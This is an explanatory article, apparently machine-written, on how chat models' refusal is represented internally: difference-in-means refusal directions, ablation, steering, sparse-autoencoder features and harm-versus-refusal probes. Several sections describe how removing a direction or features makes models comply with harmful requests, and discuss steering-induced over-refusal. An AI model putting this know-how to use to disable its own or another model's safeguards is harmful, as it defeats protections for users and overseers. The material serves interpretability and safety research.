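# How Language Models Decide to Refuse, and What This Shows About Reading Conditional Behavior

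## What does it mean for a model's behavior to depend on a condition?

Refusal is when a language model declines a user's request, replying with an apology, a warning or a change of subject instead. A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. A chat model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a language model that its developers have trained further to hold a dialogue and follow instructions. Its chat template, a fixed pattern of marker tokens, separates the user's words from the model's reply.

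A model's tendency to refuse some requests comes mostly from safety training. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined 13 openly available chat models whose developers had used one of two training methods. In fine-tuning on examples, developers pair harmful requests with replies that decline and ordinary requests with replies that help, then adjust the model's weights until such replies become likely. In preference optimization, they compare several replies to the same request and adjust the weights to make the preferred ones more likely. Both methods train the model on individual cases, without anyone writing a rule into it.

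Companies publish rules for their models, and these rules have exceptions. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, bars detailed steps for illicit or dangerous activities (OpenAI, 2025). It allows an exception when the user has supplied the restricted material and wants it transformed, but rules out other exceptions based on context, such as historical interest. How a request is framed also matters. The model should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting but should tell a shop owner how to deter it, even though a thief could use that answer. An assistant would break this rule if it always refused questions about shoplifting or if it never did. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also separates defaults, which users and developers can override, from hard rules, which they cannot. Anthropic, the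 maker of Claude, gives its models heuristics for weighing helpfulness against other values, which leaves more to judgment.

A model may learn something different from what the document says. OpenAI points out that no training process covers every situation, and that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then fail in new situations. A model that had learned only to refuse requests containing the word "bomb" would do well on a test made of bomb-making requests, but it would also refuse a question about bath bombs. Refusing a harmless request like this is called over-refusal. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse.

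Training can also push a model too far toward a fixed habit. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained models to refuse for two reasons, danger and lack of knowledge, in different orders. Models that had safety training first refused harmful requests at a high rate but lost much of their general capability and got fewer factual questions right. Models trained in the reverse order kept their general capability and factual accuracy, along with both kinds of refusal.

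### Condition, gate, response, exception

A conditional disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way when a condition holds, unless an exception applies. It has four parts. The condition is what the model must detect before it responds that way. For refusal, the condition is roughly that the request is harmful, and the response is the refusal itself. The gate is the computation that determines whether detecting the condition leads to the response. An exception is a circumstance in which the model detects the condition but does not give the response.

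All of these are somewhat messier in a real model. One response can have several conditions. For example, a model may refuse because a request is dangerous or because it doesn't know the answer. The response also needs a definition. Arditi and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", and used a separate classifier to check for harmful content because phrase-matching can't detect it. The instructions to human raters in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) define refusal more broadly, also counting replies that sound helpful but withhold the core of what the user wanted. The two definitions can give different refusal rates for the same model.

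A toy model with invented numbers illustrates the parts. Let h be the amount of harm the model detects in a request and e the weight of any exception. The model refuses if h − e exceeds 5.

| Request | h | e | h − e | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoplifting methods, no context | 8 | 0 | 8 | Refuses |
| Shoplifting methods, from a shop owner who wants to prevent theft | 8 | 4 | 4 | Answers |
| A shop's opening hours | 1 | 0 | 1 | Answers |

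Suppose a tester tries only the request without context and the question about opening hours. The model refuses the first and answers the second, which fits both "it always refuses harm" and any threshold from 1 up to just under 8. The results give no evidence about e, because e was zero both times. A thousand more requests of these two kinds would only make the wrong conclusion look better supported. The tester has to think of a request on which the exception is active.

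A model could also answer the shop owner without making an exception. Suppose it rates the owner's question as less harmful to begin with, so that h is 4 and e is 0. The difference is again 4, so it answers, and it behaves the same as the first model on all three requests. But the first model detects serious harm and answers because of the exception, while in the second the condition never held. If something suppressed e, the first model would start refusing the owner and the second would go on answering. With only these requests to go on, researchers would have to look at the computation to tell the models apart. For refusal, they at least know roughly what condition to look for, but they don't for a goal whose conditions nobody has labelled.

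### Tools for looking inside

In the toy model, h and e are written down, but in a real network researchers have to find them among thousands of unlabelled numbers. The methods for doing this come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field at length.

Current chat models are mostly transformers, and a transformer keeps one long vector for each token of its input. This vector is the *residual stream*. It starts out as an encoding of the token, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Leaving out some scaling steps, the update at token position i is

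$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \mathrm{Attn}(x_{1:i}), \qquad x_i^{\text{next}} = \tilde{x}_i + \mathrm{MLP}(\tilde{x}_i)$$

where Attn is the attention part of the layer and MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on each position separately. Because the contributions add up, a researcher can ask what each component put in. The sum carries no labels, though, and its individual coordinates need not correspond to anything a person would recognize.

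A location in this scheme consists of a *layer*, which is the stage of the computation, and a *token position*, which is the place in the text. Arditi and colleagues took their readings at the template tokens that follow the user's request, where the model has processed the whole request and is about to begin its reply. Finding where a piece of information is easiest to read does not explain how the model computed it, and the same information may be present in several places at once.

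Information moves between positions only through *attention heads*. Each layer has many of them. A head assigns weights to the current and earlier tokens and copies information from the heavily weighted ones into the current position. Some heads, for instance, find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy the word that followed it. If the dangerous part of a request is in the middle, heads have to carry that information to the end, where the reply starts. Barez and colleagues cite work in which attention weights correlated only weakly with causal importance, so pictures of the weights may be poor evidence of what caused a reply.

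A *direction* is a vector in the space of activations (the numbers the network computes on an input) that researchers take to represent a concept or behavior. They usually compute it as a difference in means, for example the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless prompts. Projecting a new activation onto this direction measures how strongly the concept is present. This works for many concepts, but some have curved or otherwise nonlinear representations, and a direction that works may not be the only one.

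The choice of prompts matters at least as much. In the toy model, h is 8 for the plain shoplifting request and 1 for the opening hours, and h − e is also 8 and 1. A direction built from those two requests could stand for detected harm or for the coming refusal, and more careful averaging would not show which. Only the shop owner's request distinguishes the two, because its h is 8 and its h − e is 4. This is also a practical problem. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), a study of replies to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, cites evidence that recognizing harm and refusing are separable in real models.

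*Features* are meant to be the meaningful units inside a model, found without deciding beforehand what to look for. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, probably because models represent more concepts than they have dimensions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a very large dictionary, and many of these entries respond to something people can name. A transcoder also uses a few dictionary entries, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from its input. A feature-level reading describes a model's behavior or goals based on which features are active.

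Flaws in the dictionary of features make such readings less reliable. Barez and colleagues report that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features. They also describe absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs, so that a feature for words starting with "s" does not activate on "short". If a harm feature does not activate, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model has detected no harm.

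An *attribution graph* links features into a chain of steps. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced a model's MLPs with transcoder features and drew a separate graph for each prompt. The nodes include the active features, the input tokens and the candidate next tokens, and each edge gives the direct effect of one node on another. Their largest replacement for an 18-layer model picked the same next token as the original on 50% of a set of test prompts. For an individual graph, they add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly, but the mechanisms may still differ, so they test the graphs by perturbing features and checking for the predicted effects. They also hold the attention patterns fixed, so a graph shows what information moved between positions but not why it moved. Because a graph omits inactive features, the graph for a plain harmful request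 has no node for an exception that is inactive on that request.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property off a model's activations. They label some prompts as harmful and others as harmless, fit the classifier, and test it on new prompts. High accuracy shows that the property can be decoded from those activations, but not that the model uses it. Researchers can check how much of the accuracy comes from the probe itself by training the same probe on random labels. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, observed that early work had largely assumed that models use the properties probes can decode. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which causal experiments can then test. In the toy model, a perfect probe for h would read 8 on the shop owner's request, even though the model does not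 refuse it.

The most direct test of use is *ablation*: remove a direction or component and see whether the behavior survives. For a direction r̂ of length one, the operation is

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r}^{\top}x)$$

which deletes the part of the activation that lies along r̂ and leaves the rest alone. If the behavior changes, the deleted part probably mattered, provided the operation did not damage something else. No change proves little. The network may hold a second copy of the information, or the prompts may be the wrong ones. Setting e to zero in the toy model turns the shop owner's answer into a refusal, but on the plain harmful request, where e was zero already, it does nothing.

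In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used ablation to measure how much the features a probe reads differ from those the model uses. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when judging factual statements true or false, and took a probe that predicts a statement's truth from the model's activations. They then ranked sparse-autoencoder features in two ways, by alignment with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. Removing features that appeared on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers, while removing those only on the probe's list flipped about 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The gap was smaller in a stricter test, where they ranked features on half the data and tested them on the other half. In that test, removing shared features flipped 12.2% of answers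 and removing probe-only features flipped 8.5%. The probe-only features therefore had some effect on the model's answers, but a feature's alignment with the probe was a poor guide to the size of its effect.

*Steering* instead adds a direction r to the activations, x′ = x + r, to see whether the behavior appears. For example, Arditi and colleagues found a single direction in each of their models where adding it induces refusal and ablating it suppresses refusal. If steering works, it shows that the direction can drive the behavior, but not that the model normally produces the behavior that way, since a large addition can act through pathways that ordinary inputs do not use. It also may not show which stage of the computation the direction affects. In the toy model, adding 5 to h for the question about opening hours causes a refusal, because 6 exceeds 5, and adding 5 directly to h − e at the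 gate has the same effect.

*Interchange patching* copies an activation from one prompt's run into another's, which avoids artificial vectors. If we copy e from the shop owner's request into the plain one, the toy model computes 8 − 4 = 4 and answers, which shows that e carries the exception. In a real network, the researcher must choose which layer, position and component to copy, and a bad choice can miss the effect or transfer several features at once.

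Patching and probing can also disagree in either direction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied transformers that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the tokens at the objects' positions, but patching those tokens no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, patching the object tokens flipped predictions, although probes recovered little of the count from them. The patching results showed that these middle-layer tokens affected the prediction, but not whether they carried the count itself or an intermediate signal used to compute it.

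## What does the refusal direction control?

Most research on how refusal works inside language models builds on the switch-like direction that Arditi and colleagues found in each of the 13 chat models they tested. The models came from five families and had between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

To find the direction, they ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and took a difference in means:

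$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{t \in H} x_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{128}\sum_{t \in S} x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

Here H is the harmful set, S is the harmless set, and x is the residual stream at layer l and token position i when the model reads prompt t. They repeated this calculation for every layer and every template token after the user's request. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, which makes 160 candidates.

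They then tried each candidate on 64 new prompts and, among those that met three conditions, kept the one whose removal most reduced the odds of refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction had to raise the average odds of refusing harmless requests above even, removing it had to leave the model's next-token probabilities on harmless requests almost unchanged, and it could not come from the last fifth of the layers. The last condition matters because a direction near the output may represent little more than the word "I", which begins many refusals. Removing it would stop the model from writing the word without affecting any decision about whether to refuse. The chosen directions came from layers between about a quarter and just over three quarters of the way through the network.

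The researchers first tested the direction by deleting it at every layer and token position while the model answered 100 new harmful requests. In Llama-3 8B, the share of replies with a refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%. The share that a safety classifier rated safe fell from 97% to 15%, so most of the replies were harmful answers, not gibberish that lacked a refusal phrase. Without the direction, Llama-3 8B would still write "I cannot provide instructions on how to make a bomb" when asked to say exactly that, so the deletion had not simply blocked the words.

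In the second test, they added r to the activations on 100 harmless requests, at the layer r came from and at all token positions. Because r is the difference between two averages, adding it moves the average harmless activation onto the average harmful one, which gives the addition a natural size. The models began to refuse. Gemma 7B declined to give three health benefits of yoga, saying yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". It also declined to list verbs in the present continuous, saying this would be illegal and unethical. The strength of the effect varied between models. On the validation prompts, the average log-odds of refusal (where zero means even odds) after addition was 7.7 in Llama-3 8B but only 0.13 in Llama-3 70B.

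### Necessary and sufficient for what?

Arditi and colleagues call the direction necessary and sufficient for refusal. "Necessary" here means that refusals nearly vanish when researchers delete the direction, and "sufficient" means that adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. Like any ablation or steering results, these don't rule out other directions or routes to refusal.

Both tests also measure the response, and they provide little evidence about the condition. The models refused the harmful prompts and answered the harmless ones. For the validation and test sets, the researchers enforced this by dropping harmful prompts that a model was likely to answer and harmless prompts that it was likely to refuse. Harm and refusal therefore always went together, so the toy model's problem of telling h from h − e arises here too. Arditi and colleagues use "refusal direction" as a functional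 name and acknowledge that the direction may represent "harm" or "danger".

We probably can't tell from the yoga reply whether the added vector made the model detect a danger and refuse because of it, or caused the refusal in some other way. In both cases the model has to write a reason, and the refusals it learned in training usually cite danger, so it would plausibly write the same sentence.

Base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to chat, give somewhat better evidence. Arditi and colleagues took the direction from four chat models and found that harmful prompts, but not harmless ones, also aligned strongly with it in the corresponding base models. They infer that safety training repurposes an existing representation. If base models never refused, the direction would have to carry something about the content of the request. However, *There Is More to Refusal in Large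 Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which base models do refuse to a substantial degree, which weakens the inference.

Other results tie the direction more closely to the response. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) used open-ended and multiple-choice versions of WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama-3.1-8B, activations aligned more with the refusal direction on open-ended questions that the model refused than on multiple-choice questions, although the subject matter was equally hazardous. In Qwen3-8B, the difference had the same sign but was close to zero. Removing the direction made refusal less likely on the open-ended questions but left the probability of the correct letter essentially unchanged, so the intervention reduced refusal without changing what the model knew.

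A single example from Arditi and colleagues suggests that the model may also keep some of its ability to tell which requests to reject when the refusal direction is removed. They asked Llama-3 8B which of five requests it should reject. Without the direction, it still picked the requests involving an explicit story, a Molotov cocktail and a violent manifesto, although its reasons no longer made sense.

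Another weakness of averaging is that it picks up anything that differs between the two sets of prompts. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) studied a different kind of refusal, in which Qwen3-1.7B admits that it doesn't know. The direction from a trained probe corresponded mainly to the opening words of such a reply, while the difference in means also picked up the topic of the question and how current it was. For safety refusals, at least, the language of the prompt seems not to matter much. *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* translated harmful and harmless English prompts and found that the direction was universal across 14 languages.

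### Cones of directions

If one direction passes both tests, others might too. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for them by optimization instead of averaging. They started with a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent so that the model would answer harmful requests with the direction removed, refuse harmless requests with it added, and answer harmless requests as usual with it removed. The resulting directions controlled refusal about as well as the difference in means, or better, and had fewer side effects. Deleting the difference in means from Gemma 2 9B lowered its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 61.1 to 52.8, while deleting the optimized direction lowered it only to 56.7.

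They then looked for whole regions in which every direction works. A *concept cone* is the set of all combinations

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

of N mutually perpendicular basis vectors, leaving out the zero vector. The coefficients cannot be negative because a negative one would work against refusal. In the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, Wollschläger and colleagues found such cones with up to five dimensions. In larger Qwen models the cones held up better as dimensions were added, perhaps because a wider residual stream has room for more distinct directions. The quality falls off, though: as N grows, more of the directions sampled from a cone do a poor job of suppressing refusal.

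This rules out the idea that each model has exactly one refusal direction, but a model with many could still make a single decision. Suppose a model refuses whenever x₁ + x₂ exceeds 5, with a harmful request at (4, 4) and a harmless one at (0.5, 0.5). Deleting either coordinate from the harmful request leaves a sum of 4, and deleting any direction between the two axes leaves less than 4, so the model answers. Adding five units along any of these directions to the harmless request raises its sum to at least 6, so the model refuses. These directions form a two-dimensional cone of refusal directions, even though the model decides by comparing one sum with one threshold.

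The basis vectors of a cone are perpendicular, but this doesn't make them independent in a network with many nonlinear layers. When Wollschläger and colleagues deleted a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means, activations in later layers also aligned less with the difference in means, and the reverse was also true. They therefore defined a stricter standard, *representational independence*, under which deleting either direction must leave the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Several directions came close to this standard and still suppressed refusal better than random vectors. In Gemma 2 2B, the success rate kept rising as more of these directions were deleted at once, and with four deleted it exceeded the rate for the difference in means. Deleting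 several differences in means from different layers did not produce a similar increase.

They conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. The additive effect shows that the directions capture different contributions, but contributions also add up in the two-coordinate example. For a request at (6, 6), deleting either coordinate leaves a sum of 6 and the model still refuses, while deleting both makes it answer. The search may also have favored similar directions, because it trained all of them on the same target replies, which came from models with the original difference in means added or removed. Wollschläger and colleagues list the shared targets as a limitation.

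### Refusals of different kinds

A model may decline a request because the request is dangerous, because the model has no body, or because the user forgot to attach a text. Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Six concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech and unqualified professional advice. Two concern things the model can't do or be, two concern incomplete or unanswerable questions, and one covers harmless prompts that only sound dangerous.

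The directions differed between categories: in Gemma, the cosine similarity between two categories' directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Sampling error can't explain this, because directions computed from different prompts of the same category had similarities of about 0.95 or more. Safety and policy refusals formed one cluster, and refusals over missing abilities or missing information formed another. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* found a similar separation with 213 matched sets of prompts. At every layer, activations before safety refusals and before "I don't know" refusals were less similar to each other than the activations for their matched control prompts were.

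When Joad and colleagues added the directions, however, the results were nearly the same for all 11. Half of their 200 test prompts called for a refusal, and they chose the prompts so that the unmodified model was right on exactly half of each kind. Steering Gemma along any of the directions made it refuse at least 92% of the prompts that called for a refusal and at least 93% of the harmless ones. Accuracy stayed near 50% because steering added about as many wrong refusals as correct ones. They describe this as one shared control knob. Part of the similarity is a ceiling effect, since the model refuses almost everything at these strengths and the directions have little room to differ. At lower strengths, the non-safety directions increased refusals somewhat more gradually, but with the same trade-off between correct and wrong refusals.

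Removing directions distinguished the categories much better. The table shows the share of previously refused prompts that each model stopped refusing, using the same test prompts for every direction.

| Model | Removing a single category's direction | Removing one direction computed from all 11 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.9% to 73.5% | 87.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.1% to 39.1% | 69.5% |
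| Gemma-2-9B | 0% to 14.1% | 81.1% |

Simple geometry may explain why addition looks uniform and removal does not. Suppose each category's direction is the sum of a shared part and an individual part, and that all these parts are equally long and perpendicular to one another. Any two categories then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, roughly what Joad and colleagues measured. Deleting one category's direction removes only half of a signal that lies along the shared part. Averaging all 11 directions mostly cancels the individual parts, so deleting the average removes 11/12 of that signal. The difference hardly matters for addition, because a large enough push along any of the 11 directions adds plenty of the shared part.

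Some results don't fit this picture. Joad and colleagues also report that removing a direction built from safety prompts sharply reduces refusals in the safety categories but leaves refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 in the others. This is hard to reconcile with the result for Gemma on the common pool, where removing the main safety direction flipped only 1.8% of refusals. In Llama-3-8B, none of the 11 directions came close to the almost complete effect that Arditi and colleagues achieved in the same model. The different prompts probably explain some of this gap, but nobody has shown how much.

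Sparse autoencoders give more direct evidence that refusals in different categories share some features. Joad and colleagues ranked features by how much more often they fired before refusals than before normal answers. They found a small core that recurred across all the categories and many other features particular to one or a few. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested a similar split by suppressing features, but only for harmful requests. Suppressing the features common to all types of harm blocked refusal more directly than suppressing those tied to particular harms.

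### What the differences do

The category-specific parts seem to affect mostly the wording of refusals. Joad and colleagues steered Gemma on 25 harmful prompts per direction and had a language model classify the refusals. With the direction from questions that treat the model as a person, all the refusals cited the model's limitations. Asked how to steal money from an old lady, Gemma replied that it was an AI and not capable of stealing. With the direction from incomplete requests, it mostly said it didn't understand. With most of the safety directions, it talked about harm and illegality. In the other models, the refusals matched the direction's category less closely. For example, the direction from questions that treat the model as a person led Llama to cite safety more often than anything else.

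Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, tried to change the wording of a refusal without changing whether the model refused. They used Gemma-2-9B, which declines both requests for harmful content and questions about its hidden instructions. The directions for these two types of prompt were about 75° apart. When they added the harmful-content direction while the model answered questions about itself, words and phrases about danger, harm and illegality rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Random vectors of the same size produced at most 2.2. The model still declined more than 80% of the time, but where it had introduced itself as Gemma, it now said it would not assist in harmful or illegal activities.

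In the reverse test, adding the self-reference direction to harmful requests had a much weaker effect. It raised the rate of phrases such as "as an AI" from 0.2 to 2.8 per 100 tokens. Each condition had only ten prompts, and the list of danger words included stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", so part of the change in danger words came from formulaic refusals rather than talk of danger.

They also removed features, 250 at a time, and the effects were selective. Removing the features aligned with the harmful-content direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55% and left refusals about the model itself at 100%. Removing those aligned with the self-reference direction cut refusals about the model itself to 35% and left refusals of harmful requests at 95%. Despite the drop to 35%, a second measure showed that the model had mostly replaced formal refusals with vaguer deflections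 and disclosed little more than before.

### Backup features

Small sets of features can also mislead because some features matter only when others are missing. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) searched, for each of 861 harmful prompts, for features near the refusal direction whose removal makes the model comply. They succeeded on 70% of the prompts in Llama-3.1-8B and 33% in Gemma-2-2B. Most of the features they removed had been inactive on the prompts where they seemed critical (77 of 110 in Llama and 1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma).

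When Prakash and colleagues removed only the active features and left in those already at zero, the number of Llama prompts that got a compliant answer fell from about 600 to 372, and the Gemma number fell from about 280 to 103. The drop is surprising because removing a feature that is already at zero should do nothing. They explain it by the *hydra effect*, in which removing the active features causes dormant ones to activate and restore the refusal. They observed this in Llama, where 74% of the backup features became active once the others were removed.

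It is much less clear what the backup features represent. In Llama, nearly all of those that became active did so on the marker that opens the text, and automatic descriptions linked about 31% to punctuation or programming syntax. Some may be responding to damage from the ablation rather than acting as a reserve built by safety training. They do affect what the model says, though. When the researchers forced them on in Gemma and asked about the benefits of meditation, moderate values produced the claim that meditation is potentially harmful, and larger values produced a refusal. In Llama, forcing them on produced only scattered instances of "no".

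Removing a single direction can work even if the model has redundant features. Arditi and colleagues removed their direction at every layer and position, so if a backup feature becomes active and writes to that direction, the ablation removes that contribution too. Deleting a list of features requires knowing about the backups beforehand, and an attribution graph of the unmodified model would not show them.

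### One control or several?

Most of these results describe the same control at different levels of detail. The difference in means is a coarse method that finds what many refusals share. Finer methods show that several directions feed into this shared signal, that each kind of refusal also has parts of its own, and that some features take over when others fail. Arditi and colleagues presented their work as an existence proof. The later studies are consistent with that claim, but not with the stronger reading that refusal has one direction and nothing else worth describing. Someone who knew only the shared control could switch refusal on and off, but could easily miss that danger, ignorance and a missing attachment are separate conditions that trigger it.

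Researchers still disagree about whether different kinds of refusal have separate mechanisms. Khindkar and Povarova consider whether two circuits each produce refusals on their own or two detectors feed one shared refusal stage. They favor separate circuits because removing features had different effects at different depths. Removing self-reference features already had some effect at layer 9 of 42, while removing harmful-content features had almost none there and a clear one at layer 20.

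That evidence is thin, since it comes from three layers and a few dozen prompts and has wide error bars. It also fits the alternative, because two detectors could operate at different depths and still feed the same later stage. At layer 31, removing the harmful-content features began to weaken refusals about the model itself as well, as we would expect if both kinds of refusal shared a late stage. Removing the direction built from all 11 categories stopped most refusals in three models, which also suggests a shared stage. A shared stage therefore seems more likely for now, though these models have at most 9 billion parameters and larger ones may separate the kinds of refusal more.

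## Does the model represent harm separately from refusal?

To tell whether a direction represents harm or refusal, researchers need prompts that the model gets wrong, either by refusing a harmless request or by complying with a harmful one. Ordinary prompts can't separate the two because the model refuses the harmful requests and answers the harmless ones.

| | The model refuses | The model answers |
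|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Refused harmful: it declines to explain how to make a bomb | Accepted harmful: it explains how to make a bomb |
| Harmless request | Refused harmless: it declines to explain how to make a bath bomb | Accepted harmless: it explains how to make a cake |

If the activations at some point in the network encode harm, they should be similar for harmful requests the model accepts and harmful requests it refuses. If they encode refusal instead, the activations for accepted harmful requests should resemble those for a harmless request, such as one for a cake recipe, because the model answers both.

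Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied this design to Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They read the residual stream at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which belongs to the chat template. They chose these positions because the models refused far fewer harmful requests without the template tokens that normally follow the instruction. This suggests that the refusal forms at least partly on those tokens, even though they add no information about the request.

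At each position, they took the activations for refused harmful requests as one cluster and those for accepted harmless requests as another. With c_RH and c_AH as the centers of these clusters, one way to place a new activation x is

$$s(x) = \cos(x, c_{RH}) - \cos(x, c_{AH})$$

which is higher when x is closer to the refused harmful requests. The researchers then checked where the mismatched requests fell. All of them were plain instructions without jailbreak tricks.

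At the end of the instruction, the requests grouped by whether they were harmful. Accepted harmful requests tended to fall near the refused harmful ones, and refused harmless requests near the accepted harmless ones. At the end of the template, the requests grouped instead by whether the model was about to refuse them. Zhao and colleagues also tried the other template tokens and the tokens just before them. The last token of the instruction was the only one where both accepted harmful requests and refused harmless requests grouped by harm in all the models.

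This result also counts against the idea that the end-of-instruction activations merely track alarming words. The harmless requests that a model refuses probably tend to sound alarming, as the one about bath bombs does, yet their activations clustered with those of other harmless requests.

The clusters at the end of the template are harder to interpret. They might reflect refusal, or they might reflect the model's mistaken judgment that a request is harmful. A model that mistook a bath bomb for a weapon would represent the request as harmful and then refuse it, so the activations would look the same whether they encoded harm or refusal. Zhao and colleagues raise this objection and use steering to address it.

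### The reply-inversion test

The harmfulness direction is the mean activation on harmful requests minus the mean on harmless ones, taken at the last instruction token. The refusal direction is taken at the end of the template. Zhao and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two in Llama 2, but adding either one made the models refuse harmless requests.

The researchers therefore needed a task in which detecting harm and refusing lead to different answers. In their *reply-inversion* test, the prompt states what a user wants to do and asks whether this could cause harm. The model has to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. More detected harm should push the answer toward "Certainly", which would normally open a helpful reply. A push toward refusing should favor "No". Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with two requests:

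| The user wants to | Without steering | Changing the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (after adding it) | "No" |
| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (after subtracting it) | "No" |

The cake example is weak evidence about the refusal direction, because a vector with no effect would also leave the answer at "No". The bomb example is more informative because adding the refusal direction makes the model deny that a request to make a bomb could cause harm. If the direction represented detected harm, adding more of it should have reinforced "Certainly".

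jamies, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, asked what the paper's "refusal rate" meant in this test. It turned out to be the share of "No" answers. But a model that answers "No" to a question about harm hasn't declined to answer. If adding the refusal direction mostly produces "No", the commenter argued, then it has failed to produce a real refusal, which is awkward for the claim that this direction mediates refusal.

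The researchers confirmed that they had counted "No" answers and said that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional name. They suspect that fine-tuning teaches models to refuse by producing certain words, and that the direction mostly carries the signal to produce them, while the context determines which ones. If the prompt did not demand one of two answers, they would expect the model to sometimes decline and sometimes reply with something like "No".

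I think the objection leaves the main result intact, since the refusal direction still failed to push answers toward "Certainly".

It does weaken the case for describing the direction as a decision to decline, because a general push toward negative words would explain the same answers. The full refusals that Arditi and colleagues got by adding their direction don't show which explanation is right, because a model that has started with "I cannot" will usually go on to give a reason, whatever made it start that way.

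### Harm signals in models that have stopped refusing

Fine-tuning can also make models accept harmful requests. When Zhao and colleagues trained models to do this, the internal harmfulness signal changed very little. In the toy model's terms, training changed how the gate responds and left h almost unchanged. Some jailbreaks also seem to lower the refusal signal without removing the harmfulness signal. A model's compliance therefore doesn't show that it failed to detect the harm.

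Zhao and colleagues used the surviving signal to build *Latent Guard*, which classifies a request by whether its activations are closer to the harmful or the harmless cluster. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model fine-tuned to filter unsafe content. On persuasion prompts that had gotten harmful answers from Qwen2, they report that Latent Guard was 75% accurate and Llama Guard 3 was 17.8% accurate. A detector that copied Qwen2's decisions would have scored zero, because Qwen2 had answered all of these prompts. Across jailbreak methods, however, the two guards were roughly comparable, with Latent Guard ahead on some.

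Detectors of this kind can depend on how their training prompts are worded. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) trained a harm probe on small chat models and tested it on harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). These prompts had an average harm score of 0.21, compared with 0.49 for unsafe prompts from the same test set, so the probe was responding to more than scary words. But harmful prompts phrased like its training data scored 0.97. Training on harmful prompts from several sources made the probe more sensitive, but also raised the share of harmless prompts it flagged from 12% to 64%.

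### Repeats of the reply-inversion test

Later attempts to reproduce the inversion result had mixed success. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, added a harm direction to two models, which flipped 33% of answers in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. Any large enough vector can disrupt an answer, so a stricter test on Llama matched the strength of the steering and compared the harm direction with random ones. In that test, the harm direction flipped no answers and pushed them toward "safe". Reblitz-Richardson therefore bases the causal claim on Qwen alone.

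Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, had more success with narrower directions in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They wrote pairs of requests with similar wording, such as plans for a hidden indoor operation to grow illegal cannabis or heirloom tomatoes. From these they computed a general harm direction v_g and a direction v_c for each of 11 categories of harm, all at the last instruction token. They then removed the general part from each category's direction:

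$$\tilde{v}_c = v_c - (v_c \cdot \hat{v}_g)\,\hat{v}_g$$

where v̂_g is v_g scaled to length one. What remains, the category residual, is perpendicular to general harm at that layer.

When they added these residuals to harmless requests, those for hate and adult content shifted the most answers from "No" to "Certainly" in all three models. Several others had almost no effect. Within each model, the added vectors all had the same length at a given layer, so length can't explain why only some worked. These results make it less likely that Llama models lack a harm signal that steering can reach, although the Llama tested here was an earlier model than the one in Reblitz-Richardson's test, and the directions were different.

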